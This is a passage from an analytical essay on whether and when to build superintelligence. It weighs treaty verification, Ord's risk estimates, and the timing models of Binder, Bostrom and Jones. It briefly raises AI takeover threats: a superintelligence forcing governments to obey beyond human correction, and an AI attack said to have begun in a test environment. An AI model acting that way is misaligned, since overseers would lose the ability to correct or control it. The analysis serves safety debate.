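which is less than 60 once d is above one in three. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect to deter a government, though they have to work before the cheat has finished. Scher and colleagues worry about this too, because a country that openly left the treaty would still have its chips and might build superintelligence quickly. They would answer with sanctions and, if those failed, with other means of disrupting the project. Against a nuclear power, that could mean risking the war that Rendall and colleagues fear.

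Another objection is that the treaty would concentrate power by giving governments new authority to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Their reply is good as long as the treaty covers a few thousand specialists and some large computing facilities, but it is weaker if people get around the research ban and monitoring has to extend to everyone.

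The treaty would also mean giving up whatever good more advanced AI might have done, including cures for diseases that are killing people now. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

The draft treaty may also be out of date already. Scher and colleagues wrote that the world must stop before anyone trains AI that can automate much of AI research, because after that a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, someone may already have trained such an AI. A treaty signed now would then need to be more intrusive than the one they designed, and they admitted in 2025 that governments lacked the will even for that one.

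### What arms control and climate agreements suggest

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites nuclear arms control as proof that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other, if they can check each other's compliance. The record supports this. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. By 1987 the superpowers had agreed to inspections of each other's missile bases, and they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it by building a huge weapons programme.

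An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a missile treaty but easier than a biological weapons treaty. Large data centres are as visible as missile bases, but a better training method can fit in a researcher's notebook. A treaty that limited only chips would have a fair chance of working for a few years, while a ban on research would be much closer to the biological weapons treaty, because violations would be easy to hide.

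Nuclear history is less encouraging about giving up a technology altogether. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. It failed because the Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviets wanted them to disarm first. Later treaties limited weapons that both sides already had, and left each able to destroy the other. Like the Baruch Plan, the treaty on superintelligence would require both sides to give up a technology, but it should be easier to accept because neither side has superintelligence yet.

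Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country promised to limit its greenhouse gas emissions. Each sets its own target and pays no penalty for missing it. The United States has left twice, and global emissions of carbon dioxide are higher than when countries signed. Trump's voluntary accord with the AI companies has the same weakness. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and industry had found substitutes for the chemicals. Scher and colleagues similarly hope to attract members by offering access to AI infrastructure, but there is no substitute for superintelligence.

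In one respect, the danger from AI should be easier to reduce than climate change. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. But the United States and China each account for much of the danger from an AI race, so each would protect its own population by stopping.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries start by sharing safety research, which they have reason to do even with enemies. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a good alignment method should spread in the same way, lowering the risk even though the race would continue.

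Binding limits on AI may come too late. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the test ban less than two months later. They did not limit the number of their long-range missiles until 1972. If binding limits on AI also took nine years to follow the hotline of September 2026, they would arrive in 2035, five years after Patel expects superintelligence.

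## Whether superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers

The strongest argument from the world's existing problems against waiting for a treaty is that something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already endanger human survival, and the cumulative risk grows every year. An aligned superintelligence, one that did what people wanted, might end most of this danger, so on this view refusing to build one is dangerous too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) suggests that such a system could help governments avoid war, counter new biological weapons and foresee the consequences of major decisions, though most of the paper concerns a separate benefit, longer lives for people now alive.

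### Ord's estimates of the dangers

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each major threat would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Threat | Chance in a century |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Man-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers, such as permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 |
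| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

These figures are Ord's personal judgement, and he says each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Critical Review of The Precipice* questions the two that matter most here, for AI and engineered pandemics. If the AI figure were three times too high and the pandemic figure three times too low, engineered pandemics would be the greater danger. But if the AI figure were three times too high and the figures for nuclear war and climate change were three times too low, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous as either.

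This weakens the reply. Someone who accepts Ord's figures and wants superintelligence in order to prevent nuclear war would be accepting a risk of about one in ten to avoid a risk of one in a thousand. The reply is stronger if it covers every danger except AI, since together these come to about 9 per cent a century, nearly as much as AI. Almost all of that risk comes from engineered pandemics and the two vaguest categories, so the case for superintelligence as a protector depends very little on nuclear war or climate change, the two problems people mention most.

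In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he thought some changes had raised the risk and others had lowered it. He gave no new figures because none of the risks had changed very much.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Toby Ord was optimistic about the climate because emissions were heading for the lower part of the range scientists had considered, and extreme warming looked less likely. For forty years, scientists had thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming. They had since narrowed this to between 2.5 and 4°C. One commenter on the piece thought that, given recent heat, "mixed" was a better description of the climate news.

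On nuclear weapons, Ord pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. He thought arsenals would probably grow. Larger arsenals would matter because one reason for his low estimate was that scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction.

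Ord took some comfort from language models being trained on a great deal of writing about human values and not being inherently agents. Companies have since turned them into agents, which makes the second point less comforting. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, he called for a moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that humanity hasn't established that it would be safe or that anyone has the right to build it. He therefore doesn't think the other dangers on his list justify hurrying to build it.

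### Binder's model of when to take the risk

The background risk might still justify building superintelligence eventually. In 2021 Damon Binder published a model of the best time to build it, which Bostrom calls "minimalist". Waiting exposes humanity to more background risk but gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk, the one-off danger of building superintelligence.

Let h be the background risk per year, p the transition risk today, and s the rate at which safety research reduces it. If people build superintelligence after t years, the chance that humanity survives both dangers is

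survival = e^(−ht) × (1 − p × e^(−st))

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, which falls as people wait. The second is the chance that the launch goes well, which rises. Waiting helps as long as the second rises faster than the first falls. Survival is greatest when the transition risk has fallen to

h ÷ (h + s)

Suppose the transition risk is 20 per cent today and falls at 5 per cent a year, so that it halves about every 14 years. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, people should wait until the transition risk is about 2 per cent. That takes about 46 years and gives humanity a 94 per cent chance of survival, compared with 80 per cent if they build now.

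If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, people should wait only until the transition risk falls to about 17 per cent, which takes less than 4 years. That wait raises the chance of survival only from 80 to 80.3 per cent. If the background risk is above 1.25 per cent a year, they should build superintelligence at once.

The speed of safety research also matters a great deal, as the following results show. They all start from a transition risk of 20 per cent.

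| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in transition risk | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 79 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 46 years | 94% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 18 years | 98% |
| 1% | 1% | none | 80% |
| 1% | 5% | under 4 years | 80% |
| 1% | 20% | 7 years | 89% |

Ord's estimates for all risks except AI come to about 0.09 per cent a year, close to the lower background risk in the table. In the 5 per cent case, a wait of less than four years would be justified only if these other risks were more than ten times as great as he estimates.

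Almost nobody expects the world to wait 46 years, but a shorter delay would also help. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent and safety research at 5 per cent, a launch in 2030, when Patel expects superintelligence, gives an 83 per cent chance of survival. A launch in 2038, Ord's median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world, gives 88 per cent.

### What the model assumes

Binder's most important assumption is that success removes all the background risk. If superintelligence would remove only some of that risk, people would face the rest with or without superintelligence, so only the removable part is a reason to hurry. If half the risk is removable, the best wait grows from 46 to 60 years at the lower background risk, and from under 4 to nearly 16 years at the higher one.

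Success might also take time to have any effect. Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still has to learn each job, and thinks the learning could take from six months to 20 years. A ten-year lag wouldn't change the best launch date in the model, because the lag would be the same whenever the launch happened. But with a background risk of 1 per cent a year, it would cut humanity's chance of survival, if superintelligence were built now, from 80 to about 72 per cent.

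The model also treats the background risk as constant. Any constant risk, however small, eventually destroys humanity, so the model implies that people should build superintelligence at some point even if it has a 99 per cent chance of killing them. Someone who cared only about the next century would disagree, because at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century without superintelligence, compared with 80 per cent if people build it today.

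The background risk also need not stay constant. If it started at 0.1 per cent and fell by 2 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 95 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely without ever building superintelligence. Ord calls a world that keeps existential risk permanently low "existential security". He expects reaching it to take decades of work on norms, treaties and institutions, but it would protect humanity without depending on a single gamble.

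The race to build superintelligence could instead increase the risk from other dangers. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* warns that a country might cripple a rival's AI projects to avoid permanent domination. Trying to build a superintelligence to protect humanity could therefore cause a nuclear war, which it was supposed to prevent.

Waiting will not reduce the transition risk either unless somebody does the safety work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more competing companies, the companies put more into speed, and a disaster becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Ten years of such competition could leave the transition risk no lower than at the start.

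Finally, the model has a single decision-maker who cares about all of humanity. Binder points out that most governments care more about their own survival, which is less secure than humanity's. A government that saw a 1 per cent chance each year of its own destruction would accept a transition risk of about 17 per cent, although the right limit for humanity might be 2 per cent. Progress in safety could then leave humanity worse off. If a discovery cut the transition risk from 20 to 15 per cent, that government would build superintelligence at once, when humanity would be better off waiting several more decades.

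### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Aschenbrenner made a more general argument for speed in 2020 and wrote later versions with the economist Philip Trammell. Their *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) starts with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.2 per cent a year and lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total is about 5 per cent.

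Moving faster through a dangerous period helps only if a safer stage follows. If the danger never fades, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. Stopping doesn't help either, because people would then live with the present danger for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

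They expect a safer stage because people become willing to spend more on protection as they grow richer, since an extra dollar of consumption means less to them and they have more to lose. The yearly risk could therefore rise and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after the economist Simon Kuznets. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tradeoff as higher risk each year in exchange for fewer years of risk.

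Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation. They set today's risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, and choose the other numbers so that the risk begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is then about 65 per cent. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. A hastier approach to superintelligence would roughly cancel that gain if it added even one percentage point to the transition risk.

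The argument changes when developing a technology is what causes the danger. Playing ten rounds of Russian roulette is equally dangerous in one evening or over ten. If every new invention carries its own fixed risk, speed makes no difference to the total. But haste may make each invention more dangerous. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power z. Doubling the speed halves the time and multiplies the yearly risk by 2^z, so

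total risk at double speed ÷ total risk at normal speed = 2^(z−1)

The total falls by 29 per cent when z is 0.5, stays the same when z is 1, and doubles when z is 2. For small risks, the chance of catastrophe changes by roughly the same proportions. Nobody has measured z for AI, but it is probably above 1 near superintelligence, because companies in a hurry have less time to test each system before they use it to build the next.

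In the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that "faster growth increases transition risk" if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. They still think some growth is safer than none. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

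The newsletter post *AI acceleration* stretches their work too far by citing it to support the claim that faster AI is the solution to AI risk. Their main result is about speeding up all technology together, and they say that promoting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of diseases may well do more for safety. They also say their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. A race to superintelligence speeds up one especially dangerous technology, with no guarantee that protective technologies will keep up.

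A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* makes a related objection. If AGI will bring a period of very high danger, people who worry about it can try to make that period less dangerous, instead of choosing between getting through it quickly and slowly. The commenter suggests spending a larger share of society's resources on safety while the economy grows as before.

The expected fall in risk also depends on good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy balances safety and consumption sensibly, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner warn that risk might not fall if coordination is poor or if people fix an AI's values before they understand the danger. Wealth would help little if people had already lost the power to spend it on safety.

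According to Harris (2023), in *Summary*, Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from technology, not consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Thorstad's criticism of an earlier draft does not apply to their later model, in which society can make itself safer by banning a risky process as well as by spending money. But a country will hesitate to ban a process that its rival uses. In a 2019 comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, "Carl" points out that fear of being conquered can lead countries to spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are.

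### Whether the obstacles are technical or political

If fear and rivalry are what keep people in danger, greater intelligence may not get them out of it.

Dismantling a nuclear warhead requires no scientific breakthrough. The world's stockpile shrank for decades after 1986 because governments chose to reduce it. Ingenuity did help them check one another's compliance. When the United States and the Soviet Union wanted fewer nuclear bombers, somebody suggested cutting the planes in half with a circular saw and pulling the halves apart on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord uses this example to argue that people give up on verification too soon. But he also says the idea was useless until both governments were willing to destroy weapons they had already paid for.

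A superintelligence might invent better methods of arms inspection, or predict the course of a war well enough to talk leaders out of starting it. It might also help one country find another's nuclear-armed submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. What it did would depend on who controlled it and what they wanted.

Money for disarmament has been scarce for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. When it withdrew, experts had to leave for other careers, at a time when Ord thought the world needed them more than it had in thirty years.

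Climate policy is partly a technical problem. Cheaper clean energy makes an agreement to cut emissions less expensive, so a superintelligence that made clean energy much cheaper could win over governments that arguments about the future had not persuaded. But progress doesn't have to wait for a superintelligence. Emissions are already lower than they would have been without the efforts of the past few decades, and countries could cut them faster with existing equipment if they were willing to bear the cost.

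Pandemic defence is the strongest case for needing more intelligence. Before COVID-19, vaccines usually took many years to develop, and experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least two. Researchers had several ready within one year. A superintelligence might shorten that to weeks, which would be extremely valuable against an engineered disease. Engineered diseases make up a large part of the background risk Ord estimates.

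But much of what would protect people from a pandemic already exists. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater, which could reveal a new disease before anyone has symptoms. Filters and germicidal ultraviolet light can clean the air in schools and offices. These methods work against unknown diseases, require little from the public and are of no use to an attacker. Ord expected a burst of spending on such defences after COVID-19, but found the spending disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

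Other weaknesses would be cheap to fix. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a budget of $1.4 million, about half that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Companies that make DNA to order were checking perhaps 80 per cent of orders for dangerous sequences. People can already see, without help from a superintelligence, that four employees are too few and that companies should check the remaining orders.

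COVID-19 also united people for only a few months before the response split along national and party lines, although Ord had expected humanity to come together in the face of a clear danger. Laboratories still make diseases more dangerous to study them, even though investigators are about evenly divided on whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak.

A superintelligence could perhaps overcome these political obstacles, but the remaining risks would depend on how much power it had over governments. If it only gave advice, governments could ignore it, as they have ignored good advice from people, and much of the background risk would remain. If it could force them to disarm and obey, it might remove nearly all of that risk, but people would have lost control and could no longer correct its mistakes, even if its goals were good. Between these extremes, two rival governments might, for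 example, both trust an AI to inspect their weapons, but they would still have to agree to the inspections.

People have sometimes changed politics without help from superintelligence. Ord notes that intellectuals a century ago widely expected societies to breed genetically superior humans as soon as they knew how. People now have much of the necessary knowledge, but almost nobody does it, because most came to think it was wrong. He thinks analysts who expect countries and companies always to follow their narrow interests would also have failed to predict that men would give women the vote. Such moral change is slow and unreliable, but it can reduce the background risk without adding a transition risk.

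### What narrower AI could do

Less powerful systems may be able to provide some of the technical help people want from superintelligence. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. When Ord wrote his book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins. DeepMind has since published predicted structures for 200 million. AlphaFold has no general ability to plan or persuade, so it could not take over the world even if its training had gone wrong.

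Similar tools could design vaccines, search wastewater for unfamiliar genes or find better materials for batteries. In 2024 Ord suggested going further and building advanced AI that answers questions but does not act as an agent. Governments could ban the most advanced agents and still get many of the benefits of AI. A ban would be harder now that companies make money from agents, and a system that only answered questions could still help a dangerous person do harm.

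In Binder's model, reducing the background risk from other causes also weakens the reason to hurry towards superintelligence. If narrower AI halved a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait for superintelligence would grow from 46 years to 60, and the chance of survival would rise from 94 to 96 per cent. If it halved a risk of 1 per cent a year, the wait would grow from under 4 years to nearly 16, and the chance of survival would rise from 80 to 84 per cent. Narrower AI could achieve more when the background risk is higher, although people who stress that risk often cite it as a reason to go straight to superintelligence.

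Narrower AI may not halve the risk, because it can't make two governments trust each other, and biological tools can help an attacker as well as a doctor. Some narrow systems also bring superintelligence closer. An AI that only writes software, for example, can help AI companies build their next model. The safest tools are those that help only the defence and play no part in AI research, such as tools that detect new diseases. Governments could fund more of these now, whatever they decide about superintelligence.

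## Whether present deaths and suffering justify taking the risk

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Everyone alive today would still die even if humanity lasted another million years. Bostrom notes that disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year.

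Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease might live for several more months without an operation. Surgery could kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. Whether and when he should have it depends on how dangerous it is, how much he would gain and whether a better surgeon will soon be available. Bostrom thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because people will still die without superintelligence, whereas someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

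His argument takes a person-affecting view, in which the only interests that count are those of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, not because later generations would never be born.

### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If building superintelligence now has a probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens expected life when

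(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent.

If success added only 20 years, (1 − x) × 60 would have to exceed 40, and the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

| Extra years of life if it succeeds | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 1,360 | 97% |

The case for taking the risk therefore depends mostly on the assumed cure for ageing. Without it, someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate of just over 10 per cent would have to expect about four and a half extra years of life for the risk to be worthwhile.

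The threshold stays high even if a cure for ageing is unlikely. If success had only a one-in-ten chance of curing ageing and otherwise added 20 years, the threshold would be 79 per cent, because even a small chance of 1,400 years of life greatly raises the average. The calculation values the thousandth year of a life as much as the next one, and people who reject that will get a much lower threshold.

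In Bostrom's formula, x is the chance of extinction. He thinks the acceptable chance of misalignment could be even higher, because a misaligned AI might spare some people. But the formula also treats death as the worst possible result, and a life of 1,400 years under a permanent tyranny could be worse than a short life.

### When to build it

People could also build superintelligence later, when it is safer, but some of them would die while they waited. In Bostrom's model, the best time to build is when the risk has fallen to

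(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying now, which he sets at 2.5 per cent to match 40 remaining years. m₁ is that chance after a success, and r is the speed at which safety research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best time comes when the risk reaches 19 per cent. Binder's rule is almost the same, but it uses humanity's yearly chance of dying out instead of a person's. Because that chance is far lower, the rule leads to much longer waits.

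Bostrom gives the best wait for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

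Very slow research gives people little reason to wait, and very fast research soon finishes the job. The longest waits come in between.

Most of these waits are probably too short. The model uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent, or 200 million deaths a year, but the real rate is a little under 0.8 per cent. The model also spreads each person's chance of dying evenly over time. Most deaths come in old age, so a short delay causes far fewer deaths than the model predicts. With the real death rate, and allowing for people to grow older as they wait, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year is about ten years instead of eight months.

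Bostrom also tests other assumptions. When the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, his basic model favours building at once. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the best wait becomes 29 years, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. The same discounting cuts the 97 per cent threshold to 44 per cent. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to build at once.

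Finally, he allows for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. With a typical estimate of this caution from health economics, the best wait in the same example is about four years. This level of caution is fairly mild, since someone with it would still accept a 40 per cent chance of death to double the value of her remaining life. Even with all these adjustments, if the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 per cent or more and falls by a tenth each year, it is still about 21 per cent at the best time to build.

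### Pausing once AGI exists

Bostrom advises moving quickly to develop AGI, then slowly to put it into general use. He expects safety research to go fastest between those two points, because developers can then study the real system and use its help. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research lowers the risk from 50 per cent today to 39 per cent by the time it arrives. The best pause is then about 16 months, which cuts the risk to 20 per cent, a larger reduction than in the previous five years.

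Safety tests can work better than a fixed pause because they let developers launch early if a system passes and wait if it keeps failing. When Bostrom adds tests to this scenario and assumes that nobody knows the starting risk, the average pause grows from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and the average risk at launch falls from 20 to 17 per cent.

The plan assumes that AGI is harmless until its launch. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment, and a system capable enough to speed up safety research might do much more damage during the pause. The plan also requires someone who is able to stop. Bostrom prefers that the leading company pause until it uses up its lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any lead is only a few months, much less than 16 months.

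Bostrom also warns that badly made pauses could do harm. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. Development might move to less careful countries, or into military projects if governments exempted them. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. A research ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose would slow the improvement of algorithms, but it is more likely to need the kind of enforcement that Bostrom fears could lead to totalitarian rule. He gives no probabilities for these dangers, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

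### Jones on wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, and Jones shows that they should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten in this example.

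How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would multiply their consumption by 55 and carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should stop at a ratio of five, which Americans have already passed, so Americans shouldn't start.

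Jones's second model has a single risk at the start, as Bostrom's does, and includes the possibility that AI lengthens life. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| What success brings | Highest acceptable risk if γ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29% | 26.5% |

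Even unlimited wealth justifies little risk of extinction, because consumption can improve a person's life only so much. Longer life can justify more risk, because extinction and ordinary death are both ways of dying, and a lower chance of one can directly offset a higher chance of the other. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on health and weakens any argument for racing to superintelligence that rests on economic growth alone.

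Jones leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends his model to include it. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found cases where a pause is the best choice.

### What AI had done for health by the end of 2026

There is good evidence that AI can improve medicine, but the benefits so far are nowhere near a cure for ageing. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but this difference could have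 been due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent, which could matter a great deal where radiologists are scarce.

Finding more cancers should save lives, but these results don't show how many. Breast cancer causes only about one in a hundred of the world's deaths, so even a complete cure would add well under a year to the average life.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports tests of a system that asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the physicians. However, the cases were simulations,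 and a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if doctors can treat the disease.

For life expectancy to reach 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, the yearly death rate has to fall to a thirty-fifth of its present level. The modest record of present systems does not refute him, because it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. He expects even AI just short of AGI to have little effect on death rates at first, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to spread. If slow trials meant that the cure arrived ten years after a successful launch, the threshold would fall only from 97 to 96 per cent. The threshold depends much more on whether anyone can cure ageing at all, which these two studies did not test.

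Better medicine can also be a reason to wait. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If ordinary progress doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait would grow to six and a half years. He agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence could justify a much longer delay.

### The old, the sick and the poor

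People who expect to die soon lose more by waiting. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, then by Bostrom's formula someone who expects ten more years of life should build once the risk is below 48 per cent, while someone who expects 70 more years should wait until it is 11 per cent. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or painful have less to lose and more to gain. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as many philosophers recommend, the best date to build comes earlier for everyone.

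One could object that old people have already had a full life. Bostrom answers that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Some old people would still prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out because young people also want to save their parents and grandparents.

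Jones likewise finds that poor people should be more willing to gamble, because extra income improves their lives more. But both arguments depend on the poor sharing in the gains. In Bostrom's models, everyone gets the same longer life, and he leaves aside which countries would benefit most. A person who would never receive the treatment should accept no risk for it. If one person in a hundred, chosen at random, received it and the others gained nothing, the 97 per cent threshold would fall to 25 per cent.

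The history of HIV treatment supports both sides. Effective drug combinations reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but for years almost nobody in Africa could get them. Cheap generic versions later saved millions of African lives. A superintelligence might make an anti-ageing treatment cheap much sooner, but its owners would have to want that, and the people with the strongest reason to hurry have the least power to make sure they benefit.

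### People who do not exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose wellbeing was central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says openly that he is setting aside the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then disown it. He also holds Bostrom responsible for first studying the view that leaves out future generations, when there may be no time to study the impersonal view.

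The omission makes an enormous difference. Suppose the average person values the survival of future generations as much as F extra years of her own life, and that these generations would be equally secure without superintelligence. Building at once is then worth (1 − x) × (1,400 + F), and never building is worth 40 + F, so

highest acceptable risk = 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + F)

If F is zero, she would accept a risk of up to 97 per cent, which is Bostrom's figure. If she cares as much about humanity's future as about her own 1,400 years, she would accept up to 49 per cent, and if she cares ten times as much, about 9 per cent. Someone who counted future people fully, and expected a population of today's size to last a million years, would accept only about 0.14 per cent.

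When Jones gives the future more weight and also assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. But in his model, people can only get longer lives by taking the risk now. If they could wait for safer AI, most of those generations would still benefit and far fewer would lose their chance to exist.

In reply to readers, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but sees it as one part of a more plausible view and worth studying separately. He also thinks that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but governments do plan for nuclear waste and climate change far beyond the lifetimes of today's voters. A view that gives future people no weight describes most people's values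 as poorly as one that counts them equally with present people.

### What people want, and whether they agree

Häggström's other objection is that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people without finding out what they want. He thinks most people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030. One could answer that they have not thought it through, since many of them would accept a dangerous operation. Häggström calls that answer paternalism, and he won't accept it when AI might kill everyone.

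Bostrom notes in a footnote that his risk figure could be read as the expected share of humanity that dies, which helps explain people's reluctance. In his simplest model, a 50 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than a certainty that half of all people, chosen at random, would die so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Most people would regard the second plan as mass murder. Jones notes that many people, conversely, think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. These reactions concern whether anyone may impose such a loss and whether humanity continues, which a calculation of expected years of life leaves out.

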